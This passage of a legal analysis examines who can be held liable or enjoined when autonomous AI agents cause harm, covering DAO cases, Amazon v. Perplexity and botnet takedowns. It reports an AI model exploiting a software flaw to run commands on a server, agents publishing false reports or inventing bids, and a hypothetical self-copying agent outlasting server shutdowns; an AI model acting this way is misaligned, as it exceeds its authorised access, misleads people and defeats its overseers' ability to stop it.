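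Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 knew it. No human at B2C2 was watching when the trades went through, so the majority looked at what the programmer who had set the fallback price knew or believed, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had not expected anyone to buy at that price by mistake, so the contracts stood. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered it obvious that something had gone badly wrong.

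The majority's approach suited B2C2's software because the software was deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. One identifiable person had chosen the price, and the program did exactly what he had written. By contrast, nobody at Anthropic wrote the sentence about seeing someone near the scene of a murder. Many people shaped the model's behaviour by training it on enormous amounts of text, and they could not have listed in advance what it would write on a given webpage.

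The rule works when somebody has set up an agent to commit a crime. A fraudster who instructs an agent to send false invoices knows that they are false, even if he never sees the emails. The rule is much less useful when the agent commits fraud without being told to.

### Offences with no mental element

A legislature can also remove the mental element. Speeding is a familiar example, and food and pollution laws contain more serious ones. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain, who was fined $250 after inspectors found signs of rats in a company warehouse. The prosecution did not have to prove that he intended or knew about each breach, because he had the authority and responsibility to prevent it.

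Soltes suggests that the most straightforward answer to misconduct by AI agents may be to hold the managers who oversee them responsible. But he notes that if a manager has to check every decision, the company loses much of the efficiency it hoped to gain from an autonomous system. A manager may also be responsible for thousands of agents and have no practical way to check them, in which case the fine falls on whoever happens to hold the job.

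An offence aimed at the company seems fairer. Suppose Pennsylvania made it a crime to run an automated system that sends the police false information, whatever the company knew. Anthropic's own account would probably be enough to convict it. But the police learned about the tip only because the company searched its logs and told them. A company that expected a conviction for every false report it disclosed might search less thoroughly or disclose less. California's regulators have a similar problem with Waymo, and a driverless-car company there can lose its permit if it fails to pass on a notice. A penalty for failing to report a known false submission within a few days would be better, because it would push companies to disclose what they find.

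British law contains a model for a compromise. Since September 2025, a large organisation has been guilty of an offence if an employee, agent or other associated person commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent this. Prosecutors don't have to show that any senior manager knew, but they do have to prove that an associated *person* committed fraud, which requires dishonesty. The offence therefore probably wouldn't cover an AI agent that invented supplier bids on its own. Parliament could extend it to conduct by an automated system that would be fraud if a person had done it. This looks like the most practical of the repairs, because a careful company would have a defence and a prosecutor wouldn't have to prove that software had intent or knowledge.

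Removing the requirement for intent or knowledge doesn't guarantee that there is someone to charge. An illegal U-turn requires no guilty mind in California, but San Bruno police had nobody to ticket when a driverless car made one, because the rule applied to drivers. The offence must also specify a company or person who can be held liable for the system's actions.

### Executive Order 14409

US federal policy concentrates on people who use AI to commit crimes. In section 4 of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), signed on 2 June, President Trump directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting "anyone who utilizes AI" to access or damage a computer illegally, or to further another crime during such access. The order names three existing statutes, on identity fraud, computer crime and fraud by electronic communication. It expressly includes "employing AI agents" to obtain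 data unlawfully for later criminal or unlawful use.

The order creates no new offence, and a prosecutor must still prove whatever intent or knowledge the underlying statute requires. It targets people who "utilize" or "employ" an agent. A hacker who sends an agent into a hospital's computers has no defence merely because the agent chose how to get in.

A case in Anthropic's October report is much harder to fit into this policy. During testing or internal use, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. If a person had done this deliberately and without permission, prosecutors could have considered charges under the federal computer-crime statute, which generally requires intentional or knowing conduct. Nothing in the company's account suggests an employee wanted the model to do it.

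The Justice Department has since created a task force for AI-related enforcement, announced on 5 November. Sidley's *DOJ Establishes Super Intelligence Task Force to Coordinate AI-Related Enforcement* (2026) lists its targets as foreign states, transnational criminal organisations, and people and companies engaged in fraud. The task force may help identify hidden operators, since federal investigators can demand records that a private person like Scott Shambaugh cannot. If investigators had identified the person behind MJ Rathbun, they would still have had to show what that person intended or knew. The newsletter agent's owner was already dead, so a prosecutor would have nobody to charge, even under a statute with no mental element.

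## Can an organisation run by software be sued when nobody is in charge?

Both prosecutions and civil claims need a defendant. In several US civil cases against decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), the defence has argued that the DAO is only software and so cannot be sued. No court seems to have decided a case against an AI agent without an owner, so the DAO rulings are the closest parallel.

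### How a DAO works

A DAO keeps its rules in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that run automatically when somebody uses them. People buy or earn governance tokens, and each token normally carries a vote. If one holder proposes cutting a fee and enough others agree, the smart contracts can apply the new fee without a director's signature. Users' payments go into a shared treasury, which the holders also control by vote.

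A DAO can do all this without registering anywhere or appointing directors, and outsiders may know its voters only by their digital wallet addresses. Like the newsletter agent, it can have money, customers and no obvious person to sue. But people still decide what a DAO does. In June 2023, DL News' *Feds grab win against Ooki DAO* reported more than 12,000 DAOs holding a total of $18 billion. Over a third of their nearly 7 million token owners actively participated in governance.

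*When is a DAO Decentralized?* (2023) explains that most jurisdictions may treat an unregistered decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) as a general partnership, which would make its members personally liable for its debts. DAOs increasingly set up a "legal wrapper", such as a limited liability company, to protect their members.

### CFTC v. Ooki DAO

The best-known case began with bZeroX LLC, an ordinary company founded by Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner. From June 2019 it ran trading software called the bZx Protocol, which let users put up collateral and bet on cryptocurrency prices, partly with borrowed money. The company held administrator keys that let it change the code, pause trading and direct users' funds. It did not register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, or check who its customers were, although the CFTC requires most such exchanges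 to do both.

In August 2021 the company transferred its keys to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO. The software kept running and charging fees, but token holders now voted on how to use the keys. The CFTC alleged that the founders believed the transfer would put the business beyond the reach of regulators.

On 22 September 2022 the CFTC announced a settlement with Bean, Kistner and their company. The founders agreed to pay $250,000, according to Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO with Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem*. The CFTC sued Ooki DAO the same day. Blockworks' *CFTC Legally Served Ooki DAO via Website Help Bot, Court Rules* reports that around 1,200 wallet addresses held the DAO's token at the time and a voting site listed 103 members.

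The CFTC first had to deliver the court papers to Ooki DAO, which had no office, officers or postal address. The agency submitted them through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in the online forum where token holders discussed proposals. On 3 October the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2022) accepted this as valid service.

Four outside groups asked the judge, William Orrick, to reconsider. They were LeXpunK, a community of lawyers and software developers; the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group; and the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz. They argued that a DAO is a technology, so suing one is like suing "the internet". They also argued that token holders are not an association in the legal sense, and that a chat box was not a reasonable way to notify them.

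Orrick rejected all of this in the court's *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022). On the first point, he reasoned that the CFTC could have sued bZeroX for how it used the keys, so it could also sue the group that took them over. The defendant was the token holders acting together, and nobody disputed that token holders are people.

California law recognises an unincorporated association when two or more people join by consent for a common lawful purpose and act under a common name, where fairness requires the law to recognise the group. The objectors said that people who cast different votes at different times had not agreed to anything together. Orrick answered that they had all chosen to hold tokens and could have sold them, and that even a vote against a proposal helped to govern the DAO. The objectors also cited rulings that street gangs are not associations because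 they have no lawful purpose. Orrick found the comparison unhelpful because running an exchange is lawful if the exchange follows the rules.

The judge found that fairness required recognising the group because the platform had allegedly broken federal law and "someone must be responsible". That argument would be weak on its own, since needing someone to be responsible doesn't prove that such a person exists. But it followed evidence of a group with a name, a treasury and a record of votes.

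California has a catch-all rule for defendants who can't be served in the usual ways. As Baker McKenzie's *Service of Process on a DAO* (2022) explains, it lets a court choose any method "reasonably calculated to give actual notice". Orrick relied on a 2002 appeals ruling that allowed service by email on an online gambling business that preferred to be contacted that way. He also had good evidence that notice had reached the DAO. Members had discussed the lawsuit in the forum, the DAO's Twitter account had mentioned it, and token holders had held an informal vote on how to respond.

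At a hearing on 7 December, the CFTC mentioned for the first time that Bean and Kistner held tokens themselves. Judge Orrick considered the electronic service sufficient, but he wanted the best notice practicable, so in an *Order to Serve Individuals or Show Cause* (2022) he told the agency to serve both men as well. The case is remembered for serving a lawsuit through a chat box, but it also involved papers for two known people who had a lawyer.

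### What the judgment against Ooki DAO achieved

Nobody appeared in court for Ooki DAO. Orrick called this a "strategic decision", but the law firm Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment* describes it as a collective action problem. Any member who came forward would have had to pay for the defence and would have identified himself as someone the CFTC could pursue for the whole penalty. A company's directors, by contrast, can defend it in court without taking on its debts. The informal vote suggests that the members considered their options together, but Kramer Levin's explanation is more convincing as an account of why no individual member came forward.

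When a defendant stays away, a US court generally accepts the factual allegations about liability in the complaint. Orrick did so in the court's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) on 8 June 2023. He held that the DAO was a "person" under the federal commodities statute, which covers associations, and that it had broken the law in three ways. The penalty was the statutory maximum for each:

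3 × $214,514 = $643,542

The judge also permanently banned the DAO from further violations and ordered the removal of its website. According to the CFTC (2023), the order extended to any company that hosted the site or registered its domain name. The result is a weaker precedent than the agency's phrase "sweeping victory" suggests, because nobody with a stake in the DAO argued the other side.

In the default judgment, Orrick took it as true that the platform was still running unlawfully and wrote that removing the website might be the only way to give the ban any effect. But closing a website does not delete smart contracts, and Kramer Levin points out that people with some technical skill can still use them directly. Whoever holds a contract's administrator keys may be able to pause it, but some contracts have no keys. These include the core contracts of the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado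 Cash, which a US appeals court held in 2024 were not property the government could block.

It is unclear whether the CFTC has collected any of the penalty. An unverified website put the DAO's treasury at over $3 million, more than four times the amount due. Kramer Levin thought the people who held the treasury's keys were probably outside the United States and unlikely to hand the money over.

The alternative is to collect from members. *Economic DAO Governance* (2024) considers it most likely that token holders are jointly and severally liable. The CFTC could then demand the full penalty from whichever member it identified first, rather than an equal share of about $6,250 from each of the 103 listed members. Orrick never decided this question, writing in his December order that it was "not clear" the CFTC could make token holders pay individually. If members live in several countries, the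 agency may also have to ask courts in each one to recognise the judgment, as *Open Problems in DAOs* (2023) points out.

The founders were the obvious people to pay, and the CFTC had already settled with them. Its order also found them liable, as members of the DAO, for debts arising from the DAO's violations, so they remained responsible for what happened after they gave away the keys.

### When token holders and investors count as partners

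Private claimants have tried to hold members liable by arguing that a DAO is a general partnership. The first ruling on this argument, *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, concerned the same trading software. In November 2021 a thief used a phishing email to get access to a developer's keys and took about $55 million in cryptocurrency. Some users who lost money sued the DAO and people connected with it for negligence.

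In March 2023 a federal court in San Diego held that the users had alleged enough for the token holders to be treated as partners, because they governed the business together and could vote to share out its treasury. Proskauer's *DAO Deemed General Partnership in Negligence Suit over Crypto Hack* describes the decision as apparently the first to consider in substance what a DAO is under state law. The ruling allowed the case to continue but did not decide whether anyone had been negligent.

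*Samuels v. Lido DAO* tested the theory against wealthier defendants. Lido lets people pool their ether, a cryptocurrency, and earn rewards for helping to run the Ethereum blockchain. Andrew Samuels bought around 130 Lido tokens on a public exchange, according to DL News, and lost money. He sued, claiming the tokens were unregistered securities. His defendants included Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, which had told Judge Orrick two years earlier that nobody could sue a DAO like Ooki.

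Samuels notified Lido by posting a *Notice of Court Order and First Amended Complaint* on the DAO's own forum, much as the CFTC had notified Ooki. Lido did not respond, but a related company called Dolphin appeared in the case and argued that Lido was "just autonomous software that runs without human management", according to the court's summary quoted in JD Supra's *The “DAO Jungle” Chronicles*.

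On 18 November 2024, in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the argument that an organisation run by software cannot be sued when nobody is in charge. In California, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership "whether or not" they intend to. Chhabria held that Samuels had plausibly alleged that the investors Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz were partners in Lido because they had taken part in its governance. A third investor, Dragonfly, also remained in the case. The partnership claim against a fourth, Robot Ventures, failed, according to Midpage's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024).

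The Defiant's *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO's Actions* overstates the ruling, which assumed that Samuels's allegations were true and left him to prove them. The most recent step recorded in *Key Crypto Class Action Trends And Rulings In 2025* (Donoho, 2025) came in September 2025, when the court found that the defence had waived any right to private arbitration by litigating for months before asking for it.

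The two judges in northern California defined membership differently. Orrick suggested that just holding a token might be enough, while Chhabria relied on participation in governance. Chhabria's approach is fairer to somebody who bought a few tokens as an investment and never voted. It also gives investors a reason not to vote, which could leave fewer people to supervise the software.

*Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that people who buy tokens later could take on "potentially limitless exposure" for what the DAO did before they joined. California's partnership statute reduces that danger, because new partners are not personally liable for debts the business incurred before they joined. They would still be exposed to liabilities that arose afterwards.

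Claimants can also fail to show that there is any organisation to sue, even when a platform has a name, working software and people making money from it. In September 2026 Judge Jennifer Rochon dismissed a lawsuit over the launch of two cryptocurrencies, LIBRA and M3M3. Lyon (2026) reports in *Burwick Law loses LIBRA lawsuit against Hayden Davis* that the judge was not convinced that one defendant, the trading platform Meteora, was an entity that could be sued. The judge also refused to let the claimants amend their complaint again.

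### Serving papers by blockchain token

Ooki and Lido both had forums. Thieves usually don't, but a claimant may be able to reach them by sending a token with a link to court papers to the wallet that received the stolen money. Anyone can send a token to a wallet without the owner's permission.

In January 2022 hackers took about $8 million from LCX, a cryptocurrency exchange in Liechtenstein. LCX traced some of the money to a wallet and sued its unknown owners in New York as "John Doe" defendants. That June, in *LCX AG v. John Doe*, a state court let the exchange's lawyers serve an order by sending the wallet a token containing a link, and the lawyers could track whether anyone clicked it.

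England's High Court allowed something similar the same month in *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown*. Fabrizio D'Aloia said that a fake trading website had cheated him out of more than $2 million in cryptocurrency. The judge let him serve the people behind it by email and by sending tokens to two wallets. Serving them this way did not get his money back, and in 2024 he lost at trial against Bitkub, a Thai exchange, because he could not prove that his coins had gone there.

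English courts allow claims against unnamed defendants only if there is some way to reach them. In *Cameron v Liverpool Victoria* (2019), a woman injured in a car crash wanted to sue the unknown driver, who had fled. The UK Supreme Court did not allow the claim because she could describe the driver only by the car and the collision, which gave her no way to deliver the court papers. The owner of a crypto wallet is easier to serve because the wallet has an address, and an owner with money in it will probably look at it again.

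These methods could work against an AI agent with a hidden operator. MJ Rathbun relayed angry reactions to its operator, so a message to its GitHub account would probably have reached the person responsible. A court might have accepted that as notice to a John Doe, although Shambaugh would still have needed a name to collect any damages. If the operator were dead, the agent might open the link and summarise the lawsuit accurately, but no human would receive notice.

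### Companies with no members

A DAO's members can be liable because they never formed a company. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has proposed nearly the reverse, a properly formed company with no members at all. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), he argues that existing US statutes already allow it. The procedure has four steps:

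1. Somebody forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The member adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a particular algorithm decides.
3. The member transfers money and other property to the company.
4. The member withdraws, leaving the algorithm in control.

The algorithm controls a legal person that can own property, make contracts and go to court, though it is not a legal person itself. One objection is that a company without members should come to an end. A model statute on which many states have based their own dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argues that this is only a default rule, which the operating agreement can override. He suggests that if a court disagreed, two companies could each be the other's only member.

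Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, accepts Bayern's reading and finds it alarming. *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) warns that companies under an algorithm's control would do best in crime and terrorism, where their advantage over companies run by people is greatest because the threat of prison doesn't deter an algorithm. LoPucki also argues that states often don't know who controls the companies they register, and that a company facing a ban in one place could move its registration to another. Governments that compete for registration fees have little incentive to stop this.

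Matthew Scherer replies in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that the statutes do not permit such companies. He argues that Bayern exploits provisions that legislators wrote for businesses with human owners, and that courts would be unlikely to read them as giving software the powers of a person. Delaware's statute gives him some support, because it dissolves an LLC that has no members unless somebody joins, normally within 90 days. The wording of the model statute is more favourable to Bayern, but its drafters probably meant to give owners flexibility rather than to allow companies without any.

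Even if Scherer is right about the law, LoPucki's practical worry remains. A state that doesn't record a company's members won't notice when the last one leaves. The company could keep trading until someone who knew asked a court to close it.

A company with no members would be easier for a claimant to sue than an AI agent with no owner. An LLC has a registered name and must appoint a registered agent to receive legal papers. If the registered agent resigned because nobody was paying its fees, many states would let the claimant serve a state official instead. The case could then proceed to a default judgment against the company.

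### The newsletter agent

To find people to hold responsible, the courts in the DAO cases looked for those who had founded the organisation, voted on its business or stood to profit from it. The parts supplier could try the same search against the newsletter agent, but its founder is dead, nobody votes on what it publishes, nobody can open the wallet that holds the subscription money, and the subscribers are only customers. Orrick's reasoning would not apply because an association or a partnership needs at least two people, and here there was only ever one.

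If the man had set the newsletter up as a DAO with three friends, the supplier would have a much better case. Any friend who was still voting on the DAO's business when the false report appeared could be liable for the whole $100,000, even if he had never read the newsletter.

If the man had used Bayern's method instead, the supplier could sue the company and would probably win a default judgment for $100,000, but the company would have only $40,000. A court could appoint a receiver to take charge of the company's property, but the receiver would not have the keys to the wallet. Limited liability would normally protect the man's estate from having to pay the rest.

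## Can a court order stop an agent that cannot be punished for contempt?

The parts supplier in the newsletter case has lost $100,000, and the false report is still online. Damages wouldn't take it down, so the supplier needs an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. People obey injunctions largely because disobedience is contempt of court, punishable by fines or prison, but a court can't fine or jail software.

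### What makes an injunction work

An injunction must bind a particular person who knows about it and can do what it requires. The court must also be able to penalise refusal. If a judge orders a factory owner to stop dumping waste and the owner carries on, the judge can impose a fine for every further day of dumping. This is civil contempt, which is meant to force compliance. Criminal contempt punishes wilful disobedience that has already happened.

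Inability to comply is a defence to civil contempt, as the US Supreme Court confirmed in *United States v. Rylander* (1983). If a judge ordered the dead man's heirs to shut down the newsletter agent, they could answer that they had no keys, and fining them would achieve nothing.

Rule 65(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lists the people whom a US federal injunction binds, provided they have actual notice of it:

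- the parties to the case
- the parties' officers, agents, servants, employees and attorneys
- other persons in "active concert or participation" with any of them

The list stops a company from evading an order by having an employee or a friendly contractor do what it forbids. It includes "agents", but software is not an agent in this sense, just as it is not one for vicarious liability. The rule's heading is "Persons Bound", and its last category covers "other persons", which implies that the earlier categories cover persons too. An AI agent is therefore in much the same position as a company's lorry. The order binds the company, and the company violates it by sending the lorry somewhere the judge has prohibited.

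An AI agent can read a court order, and it might comply if its training or instructions favour obeying courts. If it didn't, the judge would have no punishment to threaten it with.

If a company does operate the agent, civil contempt is easier to prove than most crimes. The Supreme Court held in *McComb v. Jacksonville Paper* (1949) that "it matters not with what intent" the defendant broke the order. A company could therefore be in contempt for something its agent did, even if no employee wanted or expected it. Some courts, including the federal appeals court for the western United States, excuse a defendant who took all reasonable steps to comply. With an unpredictable agent, much of the argument would be about whether a reasonable company would have switched it off.

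### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon tried to get an order of this kind against Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop for its user. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the browser runs on the user's own computer, and when the user asks for a product on Amazon, the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next.

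Amazon tried to block the assistant technically and sent Perplexity a letter telling it to stop. Neither worked, so Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, in breach of the store's terms.

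On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order meant to last until the case is decided. She considered it a close question, but thought Amazon would probably win because Amazon itself had not authorised the access, even if its customers had. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the appeals court put the order on hold the day it was due to take effect. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) note in a legal alert that it never came into force.

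On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, threw out the injunction. The federal statute required Amazon to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation. The judges found that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, and that the user accessed the store with the assistant's help. The assistant couldn't count as the intruder either, because the statute "contemplates access by a person", however advanced the tool. The judges also worried that a ruling for Amazon could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity get in.

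The other conditions for a preliminary injunction also favoured Perplexity, according to Retail Insight Network. They include whether the claimant faces harm that money can't repair and whether the order would serve the public. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

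Yona reports in *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers* that Amazon asked the full court on 18 August to rehear the case. The court refused on 10 September. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that eleven days later Amazon filed an amended district court complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. That accusation could matter a good deal, because the August ruling depended on how Perplexity's system works. For now, Perplexity is under no order to keep its assistant out of the store.

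Amazon had a company to sue, and Perplexity could presumably have programmed Comet to refuse to shop on Amazon. Amazon lost because the law it chose forbids access by a person, and the court decided that the person accessing the site was the customer. The judges stressed that they were interpreting only the word "access" on these facts, and they left other claims open. Wilson Sonsini mentions trespass and interference with contracts, and advises companies with AI agents to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the sites their agents visit. A company whose agent browses from the company's servers could therefore lose a similar case.

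Under this reasoning, if only a person can access a computer and no user told the agent to visit the site, it is hard to identify anyone who broke the statute. A court might look to whoever started the agent, but if that person had died years earlier, there might be no violation for an injunction to stop.

On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, without waiting for the courts, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the stores where Muse shops. Constantin reports that Muse users see a message saying that access by an unauthorised AI agent breaches the conditions of use. A block like this needs no defendant and would work equally well on an ownerless agent, provided the website can recognise it. Recognition can be difficult, since Amazon says Muse does not identify itself while browsing, and its attempts to block Comet had failed.

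### Unnamed defendants and newcomers

A court can issue an order against someone without knowing their name. Shambaugh, for example, could in principle have asked for an injunction against "John Doe, the operator of the MJ Rathbun account" and served it through that account.

Such an order would have deterred the operator only if someone might identify them later. An operator who knowingly left the agent running and was then identified would have faced contempt proceedings as well as any damages. A lawsuit would also have let Shambaugh ask the court to subpoena GitHub and the model providers for the operator's name, which may be more useful against a hidden operator than an order to stop. However, US courts usually require some evidence of a valid claim before they unmask an anonymous speaker.

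English courts can go further and bind people who have not yet done anything. In *Wolverhampton City Council and others v London Gypsies and Travellers and others* (2023), the UK Supreme Court considered injunctions that 38 local authorities or groups of them had obtained between 2015 and 2020 to prevent unauthorised camping on their land. The councils couldn't name the defendants because they didn't know who would arrive next. Suing the people already there was of little use, since by the time a case began they had often left and others had replaced them.

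The Supreme Court unanimously held that judges have the power to make these "newcomer injunctions", which potentially apply to anyone in the world. It noted that courts had invented several new kinds of injunction in the past 50 years, including orders freezing assets and orders blocking websites. Local Government Lawyer explains that a newcomer injunction binds anyone who has notice of it while it is in force. In encampment cases, a council must meet strict conditions:

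- It must show a compelling need that no other remedy adequately meets.
- It must advertise the application widely, so that people likely to be affected, or groups representing them, can object.
- It must tell the court about anything a newcomer might say against the order.
- It must display the order prominently at the site and tell newcomers that they can ask the court to change or cancel it.
- The order must not last too long or cover too wide an area.

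The court must also be satisfied that the order is just and convenient on the facts.

A newcomer injunction binds only people, so it couldn't bind the newsletter agent, even though an agent that moves from one server to another is somewhat like a constantly changing group of campers. It could bind whoever next hosts the agent or restarts it by putting money in its wallet, if that person knew about the order.

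The conditions would be hard to satisfy, though. A council can put a sign on a field, but someone who restarts an agent from another country may never see a notice on its website. It is also unclear what area would be proportionate for software that can run anywhere. The Supreme Court also relied on the fact that travellers rarely have any right to camp on the land, so there is usually no real dispute to resolve, whereas there can be a real dispute about whether a report on a company's finances is false.

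American judges are more cautious. In a 1930 patent case, *Alemite v. Staff*, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a court "cannot lawfully enjoin the world at large". Rule 65(d)(2) reflects the same idea, because its list of the people an injunction binds does not include an outsider who acts independently of the parties.

### How Microsoft disconnected the Waledac botnet

An agent needs a computer to run on, and usually an internet address, a language model and a way to pay for things. If the companies that supply these withdraw them, the agent stops even if nobody obeys a court order on its behalf. Microsoft has used this method for years against botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely.

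Waledac was a botnet of this type. It had infected hundreds of thousands of computers, and Microsoft believed it could send more than 1.5 billion spam emails a day. The infected machines received their orders through internet domains, most of them registered to people in China. In February 2010 Microsoft sued 27 "John Does" in a federal court in Virginia, and the case went as follows:

1. Microsoft filed the case under seal and asked for a temporary restraining order without telling the defendants. A claimant who does this must show that serious harm would occur before the other side could be heard. Microsoft's argument was that the operators would move the botnet if they had any warning.
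2. The judge ordered VeriSign, the company that runs the registry of all .com addresses, to disconnect 277 domains. VeriSign is based in Virginia, so the court could reach it easily.
3. VeriSign cut the domains off, and the infected computers could no longer use them to get instructions.
4. Microsoft then made the case public and notified the domains' registered owners, who could come to court and object.
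5. The court replaced the temporary order with a longer one, and later gave Microsoft a default judgment because the operators never appeared.

The secrecy lasted only days. Under the federal rules, a restraining order made without notice normally expires after 14 days unless the court extends it. The claimant must also usually put up money in case the order turns out to be wrong.

Nobody had to find the operators or persuade them to stop, which makes Waledac the best precedent for an agent without an operator. A claimant who can't tell whether an agent's operator is hidden or dead could sue "John Does" in the same way, at least until it learned that no such person existed.

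### When a service provider has to comply

VeriSign had done nothing wrong, and a court needs some legal basis for giving orders to an innocent company. The last category in Rule 65(d)(2) may provide one, but judges disagree about how much help counts as "active concert or participation". In *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), a family won an injunction by default against people who had defamed them online, then asked the court to enforce it against the website that hosted the posts, Ripoff Report. An appeals court refused because the site had merely left the posts up. In 2015 a New York judge reached the opposite result with Cloudflare, a company that helps websites load quickly and stay online, which kept serving a copy of the banned music site Grooveshark after learning of the order.

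A company that rents a server to an AI agent looks more like Cloudflare, because it continuously supplies power and computing. But the rule covers people who act together with somebody the order binds. If the agent has no owner, the order may bind nobody, in which case the host isn't helping anyone disobey it.

A federal court can also use the All Writs Act, a 1789 statute that lets it issue orders necessary to carry out its other decisions. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed an order that made a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers dialled on two lines. The company was closely connected to the matter, the work was easy and paid, and the FBI couldn't have done it without the company's help. An order for a model provider to disconnect one account would probably meet that standard, but an order to search millions of customers' requests for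 an agent that keeps opening new accounts would be much harder to justify.

### Foreign hosts, copies and bystanders

In the Waledac case, an American judge could have Chinese-owned domains disconnected because the .com registry is in the United States, but the judge couldn't have forced a hosting company in Moscow to act. When Microsoft went after another botnet, Rustock, in 2011, it needed help from the Dutch police with the part of the network outside the United States.

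A court order is harder to enforce against an agent that copies itself. In October 2020 Microsoft got a court order against Trickbot, a botnet that criminals used to spread ransomware. Microsoft and its partners disabled 62 of the 69 servers they had first identified. The operators brought 59 new ones online, and Microsoft disabled 58 of those, but Trickbot still survived into 2022. A self-copying agent could replace lost servers without human operators, and a claimant with a smaller budget than Microsoft's would soon have to give up.

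Disconnection can also hurt people who have nothing to do with the case. In June 2014 a court in Nevada let Microsoft take control of more than 20 domains belonging to No-IP, a small company whose free web addresses criminals were using to run malware. Microsoft intended to block only the malicious traffic, but No-IP said millions of innocent users lost their connections. Microsoft blamed a technical error. Within two weeks it had returned the domains and accepted that No-IP had not knowingly taken part. No-IP had no chance to object beforehand, and it complained that Microsoft could have asked it to block the addresses.

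Orders against absent defendants are open to fraud too. Amazon is contesting transfers of money in more than a dozen trademark cases in Chicago, each against large numbers of online sellers. Law360's *Amazon Flags Possible Abuse In Chicago 'Schedule A' Suits* reports that Amazon, which is not a party, is investigating whether some of the lawsuits were brought to extract money it had frozen for other reasons. Law360's *Amazon Says Chinese Videos Reveal TM Suit Payout Scheme* reports that Amazon has since found Chinese-language videos in which someone describes using federal lawsuits this way. If the suspicion is right, the sellers and the people suing them may have been working together. An ownerless agent would suit such a scheme even better, because it would never appear in court to contradict the claimant.

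These risks are a reason to give the service provider a hearing, in advance where possible, and to make the claimant pay the provider's costs. In *Cartier v BT* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held that luxury brands had to pay internet providers' costs of blocking websites that sold counterfeits.

### Stopping the newsletter

If a publishing company had run the newsletter agent, an injunction would be enough, because the company would have to take the report down or face fines. But the owner is dead, and an order against the estate would bind an administrator who can't operate the agent. An order against persons unknown would bind nobody, and an English newcomer injunction might at most deter someone from restarting the agent later.

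That leaves the companies whose services the agent buys. They differ a lot in how much they could do:

| Service provider | Effect of cutting the agent off | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Server host | The agent stops and the report goes offline | The money in the wallet, and any copies other people have made |
| Domain registry | Readers can't find the newsletter at its usual address | The agent, which could register a new address |
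| Model provider | The agent can't write anything new | The false report, and the option of buying another model |
| Payment firm | Subscription money stops arriving | $40,000, enough for more than 16 years at $200 a month |

The supplier should start with the server host, but forcing the host to act could be difficult in the United States. Judges are reluctant to suppress a publication before a court has found it false. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also protects online services from liability for what others publish through them. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer won a default judgment over defamatory reviews, and the trial court ordered the review site Yelp to delete them. The California Supreme Court threw out the order against Yelp, and the leading opinion relied on section 230.

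The supplier could reply that section 230 covers information from another "person or entity", and that an ownerless agent is neither. Nobody seems to have tested this argument. The host would answer that the dead man provided the information by setting up the agent.

An informal request to the hosting company might work better. Hosting companies normally reserve the right to close accounts that break their terms, and this host has no living customer who could complain. An administrator of the estate could ask it to close the account, but would have to prove that the account was the dead man's if the agent rented the server using only its wallet. A cautious host might still want a court to declare the report false first.

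Turning off the machine removes the false report from the newsletter's site, but nobody will publish a correction. The supplier itself would have to send the court's findings to its former customers.

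## How does maritime law proceed against a ship instead of its owner?

Courts that hear shipping cases can seize a ship, which stops it from operating, and then sell it to pay the claimants. Switching off the newsletter's server would stop the agent but leave the supplier unpaid.

Suppose a cargo ship hits and sinks a survey vessel off Seattle, causing a $4.0 million loss. The cargo ship belongs to a company registered in the Marshall Islands that owns nothing else and does not answer letters. A judgment against the company would be hard to collect, so the survey firm brings an action in rem against the ship.

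### From the lien to the auction

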